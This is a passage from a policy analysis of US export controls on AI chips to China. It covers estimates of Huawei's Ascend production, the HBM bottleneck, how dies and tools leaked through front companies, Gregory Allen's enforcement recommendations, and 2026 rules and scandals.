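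In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited another estimate, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Epoch AI rates one B300 as equal to 6.75 Ascend 950s on paper. At that rate, the range would be about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Method | Figure |
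|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Stock by early 2025 | TSMC dies | Interviews | More than 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Stock by late 2025 | TSMC dies | Supply-chain model | More than 2.9 million |
| Kessler | 2025 | Chip capacity | Official assessment | At most 200,000 |
| TechNode (Mizuho) | 2025 | Chips shipped | Broker's forecast | 700,000 |
| Gulf News | 2025 | Dies, including inventory | Huawei's reported plans | Up to 1 million |
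| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Finished chips | Supply-chain model | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Finished chips | Other analysts' estimates | 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | Chips with Chinese HBM | Supply-chain model | 250,000–300,000 |
| AI Frontiers | 2026 | Chips with Chinese HBM, all designers | Memory estimate | About 600,000 |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Dies, including inventory | Huawei's reported plans | Up to 1.6 million |
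| Feith | 2026 | B300-equivalents | Institute for Progress estimate | 62,000–160,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Finished chips, any memory | Model by memory source | 1.5 million |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million is equivalent to about 700,000 chips, so it does not match Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Huawei used its stock of TSMC dies over several years, so that total can't be compared directly with one year's output. CSIS's figure of 400,000 910Cs a month was a ceiling, not a forecast.

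Kessler's figure still doesn't match the other estimates. He was describing capacity, which should be higher than output, but SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM, nearly six times his number.

### Memory became the limit

Allen paid most attention to SMIC's tools and yield. The later models suggest that these matter less in the short run than HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that HBM is the tighter constraint. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but not to restore access to TSMC or allow more lithography tools.

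A calculation with Allen's pessimistic 20 percent yield gives a similar answer. At about 54 good dies per wafer, Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would take about 4,100 wafers per month, allowing for packaging losses. If the TSMC dies had run out and SMIC also had to make the dies for all 430,000 910Cs, that would take another 5,600. The total is about 16 percent of the 60,000 wafers per month of capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. Yield could be worse on the newer process SMIC uses for the 950, but it would have to be several times worse to become the main limit. Packaging capacity could still limit output, in which case Epoch AI says its later forecasts would be upper bounds.

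News from late 2026 doesn't suggest that the shortage has ended. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply can't keep up with demand. Downing (2026) wrote on November 25 in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, even though Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic, unless the unnamed manufacturer is Chinese and larger than outsiders realize.

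### How Allen's forecast held up

Allen forecast millions of chips within a year or two. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to 2.3 million, and including the 507,000 that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 brings the total to about 2.8 million. On those numbers, Allen was right that Huawei would make millions within two years. It probably didn't do so within one, since the total would have been about 1.7 million by March 2026, assuming steady production through the year.

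The margin is small. Without the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM, the two-year total falls to 2.06 million. SemiAnalysis's figures for the same two years add up to 1.1 million, and the plans Bloomberg described add up to at most 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's 2.3 million units amount to roughly 1.45 million H100-equivalents on paper, and less in practice because of Huawei's software. Allen was about right on the number of chips, but partly because a third of them are 950PRs, which he hadn't foreseen. Huawei announced the 950PR only in September 2025, and it doesn't need the HBM he was counting.

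### Is Huawei falling further behind?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia even as it made more chips. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the companies' published roadmaps implied they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. In McGuire's median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, but its total computing output as a share of Nvidia's falls from under 3 percent to 1 percent. If all of Huawei's numbers are doubled, the share still falls from 5 percent to 2 percent.

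McGuire described his high scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of 805,000. He also cited SemiAnalysis for a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips, but its estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026. His high scenario is therefore the better starting point for 2025. Using it doesn't change the conclusion, because Huawei's share falls in that scenario too.

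He also noted that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C, and suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the earlier chips, which fits the teardown and the die count. According to Peddie, Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip, the 960, by three quarters. McGuire had expected the 960 to be Huawei's first chip to beat Nvidia's H200, but not until the end of 2027.

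A falling share matters most to American and Chinese labs competing to build the best model. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that 2 to 3 million AI chips is "tiny" next to the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents he expects the United States to produce in 2025 and 2026. A Chinese company that can't get enough Nvidia chips cares more about how many Ascends it can buy, and in McGuire's high scenario their number grows fivefold in two years.

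Epoch AI's longer forecast complicates McGuire's argument. It expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, slightly more than the 880,000 it expects in 2026 with foreign memory and the 950PR included. But if foreign HBM and the 950PR are excluded, Nvidia's lead shrinks from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028, or from 71 times to 32 when measured by memory bandwidth. Huawei's domestic supply chain could therefore be catching up from a very low base even while the loss of foreign memory limits the company's total output.

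## How the controls leaked and what Allen recommended

Logic dies, memory and chipmaking tools reached Huawei and SMIC by different routes, and only some of the steps broke US law. Here again CSIS relied mostly on unnamed sources, though members of Congress have since stated some of the same information publicly.

### Dies ordered through front companies

After 2020 Huawei could no longer order chips from TSMC, so other companies ordered them for it. According to an August 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

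Customer checks were the weak point because, before the Foundry Rule, foundries relied largely on what customers told them about a chip and who would use it. CSIS says TSMC's shipments violated US export controls, but a foundry can break the rules without knowing who its real customer is, so the violation doesn't show that TSMC took part in the deception.

It is also unclear whether TSMC will be penalized. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Sixteen months later, the committee still called the penalty "potential" in its letter.

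### Memory bought before the deadline

Huawei was able to stockpile HBM mainly because the US was slow to write its rules. Bloomberg reported the planned HBM controls in August 2024, but they didn't take effect until December, and until then Chinese buyers could legally stock up. Allen compared this to a government that can't decide whether to launch a surprise attack and settles on "attacking without the surprise."

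By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung supplied more than half of its stacks in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline, so that month may have mattered more than the months before it. An immediate deadline might have prevented those sales, but keeping the plan secret would not have.

CSIS describes the purchases as legal but says Huawei may have made them through shell companies. The 2020 restrictions applied specifically to Huawei, so memory that reached Huawei through an intermediary may have needed a license even while other Chinese companies could buy freely.

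The government was just as slow to deal with the H800. Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 they knew Nvidia's adapted chips had defeated the purpose of the October 2022 rule, but BIS didn't change the thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, a figure that includes some chips with little use in AI.

### Tools that changed hands inside China

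SMIC was short of American etching, deposition and inspection tools. The United States had barred some of these tools from China altogether but restricted others only for certain users and uses. A factory making older chips could buy the less restricted tools, often without a license, but SMIC's 7-nanometer plant could not.

According to CSIS's industry sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan all bought such tools legally. SiEn and Pensun told their American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometers, and denied any affiliation with Huawei. They had too few customers to keep all the equipment in use, and a source described their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can." In late 2024 they agreed to sell the surplus, and the deal closed in early 2025.

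Moving the tools to SMIC required a new export license. CSIS presents the transfer as a choice to break the law, and says SMIC's use of American equipment to make 7-nanometer chips was already illegal.

The earlier purchases may not have been entirely legal either. If SiEn or Pensun already planned to pass the tools on, they gave their suppliers false information. CSIS also doesn't explain how a factory belonging to Huawei, which was itself under US restrictions, could buy the equipment legally.

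Such controls work only if someone can check where a tool is after delivery. A countrywide ban doesn't need that check, but it ends sales to Chinese factories that really make older chips.

Smuggling of Nvidia chips exposed a similar problem with inspections. Allen thought there had been little demand for smuggled chips while Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, and his sources said large-scale smuggling began in early 2024. The Information found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

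### What Allen recommended

Most of Allen's recommendations are about enforcing the rules that already exist. In March 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police exports of everything with both civilian and military uses. Allen wanted Congress to give it more money, skilled staff and enforcement agents, and better technology for analyzing data. He repeated the request in House testimony that April. With better data, BIS might have noticed a little-known designer ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of wafers, or a factory buying more tools than it needed to fill its customers' orders.

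He also wanted help from the intelligence agencies, which had been deeply involved in enforcing export controls during the Cold War. And he worried about cuts elsewhere in government. In February 2025 the Justice Department had disbanded a unit that investigated companies for evading sanctions and export controls, without saying who would take over its work.

Allied cooperation matters because American companies don't make every tool that SMIC needs. SMIC bought its lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and stockpiled them before the Dutch controls began in mid-2023. Allen warned that the Trump administration might cause allies to stop cooperating.

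For foundries, he recommended penalties that would be "colossal" compared with the revenue from supplying Huawei. He was concerned that a vetted chip designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf, or that Huawei might try Samsung or Intel next. A fine of F deters a company that gains G from a sale only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it will have to pay. Suppose a foundry makes $250 million in profit on $500 million of wafers. A $1 billion fine outweighs that only if the chance of paying it is above 25 percent. A large fine that the government never collects may therefore deter less than a smaller one that it reliably does.

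In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December testimony to the Senate, Allen (2025) called the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important. He also pointed to a gap in them, which is that American toolmakers can still legally train and advise Chinese factories that make older chips. He suspected that some of these factories had deceived the toolmakers to get advice for advanced production.

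Allen thought the worst policy was "to regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement," which has nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls without the strategic benefits. He thought the phrase fairly described the first Trump administration and much of the Biden administration.

In his Senate testimony, Allen said that the Chinese memory maker YMTC started a campaign in 2019 to replace its American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant US export controls applied to the company yet, but the threat of them was enough to make it look for alternatives. Only controls that keep tools and chips out of China, however, can slow its progress.

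### The case that controls backfire

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that the restrictions had helped make DeepSeek efficient, because Chinese labs that couldn't get the best chips learned to do more with what they had. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a related argument about hardware. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), he believes that tighter controls would help China become self-reliant sooner and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on American computing power. His argument could be right even though Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China.

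Several CSIS publications are also much more skeptical of controls than Allen. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation. Wessner said in congressional testimony that Chinese companies had made substantial progress in chipmaking equipment and materials despite the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* uses Huawei as its main example. The 2019 restrictions seemed to put the company into irreversible decline, but it made rapid progress in replacing American technology.

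CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that although Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency, some Chinese companies and researchers weren't fully committed to it until the controls gave them a reason to be. A factory that can buy the best American etching tool has little reason to try a worse Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker never gets the customers it needs to improve. Once the factory can't buy the American tool, it has to help its local supplier get better.

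Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described a similar effort. In February 2025 he told Xi Jinping, China's leader, that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

### Allen's replies

The first of Allen's three replies to Zhang was that AI companies everywhere were already trying to become more efficient, because efficiency saves money. DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. This is a good answer on AI models, although Allen conceded that the H800's slow links had influenced which techniques DeepSeek worked on. It is weaker on chips, because Allen told the Senate that US controls had made Chinese leaders and companies keener to develop domestic equipment. He argued only that their being keener didn't mean they would succeed.

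Allen also asked how much further ahead China would be without controls. Nobody can observe that, but there is some evidence. SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2018, and the first Trump administration blocked the delivery, which is one reason for SMIC's low yields. A Tencent cloud executive said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's worst problem. Chinese executives might exaggerate the shortage to excuse falling behind, but they have no reason to want to strengthen the American case for controls, which such statements do.

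Allen's comparison with other industries is less conclusive. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars without US export controls to push it, and the think tank FDD (2025), which supports the controls, notes that Beijing's chip drive dates back to at least 2014. These examples show that selling freely to China doesn't prevent Chinese competition, but controls could still affect how quickly that competition develops. Allen also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a few cases.

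Allen's last reply was that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for everyone, so each chip it didn't sell in China went to a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. This argument is convincing as long as the shortage lasts. He made a similar point to the Senate about chipmaking tools, citing ASML's finance chief, who said the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, wherever the factories are.

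None of these replies fully answers Huang's argument about dependence. Allen responded to it in the Senate by saying that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. The analogy is imperfect because a navy doesn't choose submarines the way thousands of companies choose chips, and every Chinese lab that uses Nvidia's software is one fewer helping to improve Huawei's.

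But Beijing can overrule those companies. Before the 2020 restrictions on Huawei, it had already ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to remove all foreign technology within three years, and Rhodium Group says Beijing is now trying to do without American chips. Huang's strategy would need Beijing to accept a dependence it has been trying to end for years.

The objection that export controls push China toward self-reliance is strongest against controls that leak. Such controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers but still let them get foreign parts to use while they do it.

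### What Washington did in 2026

BIS asked for more resources, as Allen had recommended. It requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, more than double the budget Allen had cited, and Kessler wanted over 300 more enforcement positions, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. By July 2026, however, BIS had gone eight months without adding anyone to the Entity List while the United States pursued a trade agreement with China.

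It was also unclear whether the Foundry Rule still worked. The rule presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. This presumption got its force from a worldwide license requirement in a separate Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation.

In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Kessler that this had reopened the loophole Huawei had used. Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal, but TSMC's sales to Sophgo were illegal too, and they happened anyway. The Foundry Rule was supposed to make foundries check before they shipped.

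The House committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, was more cautious in his August letter. He wrote that, as far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule, but that BIS needed to confirm it still applied. Neither letter identified a confirmed case of chips getting through the gap.

### Megaspeed and the November rule

In November 2026, a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, made enforcement far more urgent. In October 2023, the United States had barred sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore entity three weeks later, and that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which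 suppliers could ship without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Much of the rest is alleged. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. Huang, who resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, told senators he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have yet to establish how many of the chips reached China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on November 23. If the department did pause its investigation, a bigger budget would not have been enough, because BIS already had a case and didn't pursue it.

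BIS released a new rule on November 16. According to its announcement (BIS 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. This is unusual because BIS is normally responsible for these rules.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It also restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

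For Huawei, the foundry provisions matter more. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips, and gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome it. The tighter terms apply to unvetted designers that are based in certain countries or have an ultimate parent there. They would cover Sophgo because it is a Chinese company. A front company based elsewhere might still get through if its owners were well hidden, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully foundries investigate ownership.

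A bill called the MATCH Act would cover chipmaking tools, which the rule's main provisions don't. McGuire says it would ban all exports to China of ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced the company can still sell there. A countrywide ban would avoid the problem of tools moving between factories, although SMIC would keep the machines it already has.

It would also need Dutch cooperation or a way to compel it. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on China in April, cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. On December 5, McGuire expected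 Congress to pass both bills by the end of 2026.

### What stricter enforcement might change

Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies. Under a transactional approach, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would stop smuggling, restrict remote access and withdraw the licenses for Nvidia's H200.

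Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. If the American total hardly changes, that means about half of China's computing power in 2027 would otherwise come from those three sources. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

| Growth in Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, transactional approach | Gap in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
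| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement widens the gap far more if Chinese production stays weak, so blocking Nvidia chips would achieve much less if SMIC and Huawei kept getting chipmaking tools and memory.

The table also provides a rough test of Huang's argument. Suppose strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow strongly, and production would have stayed weak under the transactional approach. On Rhodium Group's numbers, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Even this extreme version of the self-reliance effect would only cancel out the benefit of enforcement by 2030, and the United States would have had a larger lead in 2027. After 2030, though, China would have a stronger chip industry under strict enforcement than under the transactional approach.

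Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.
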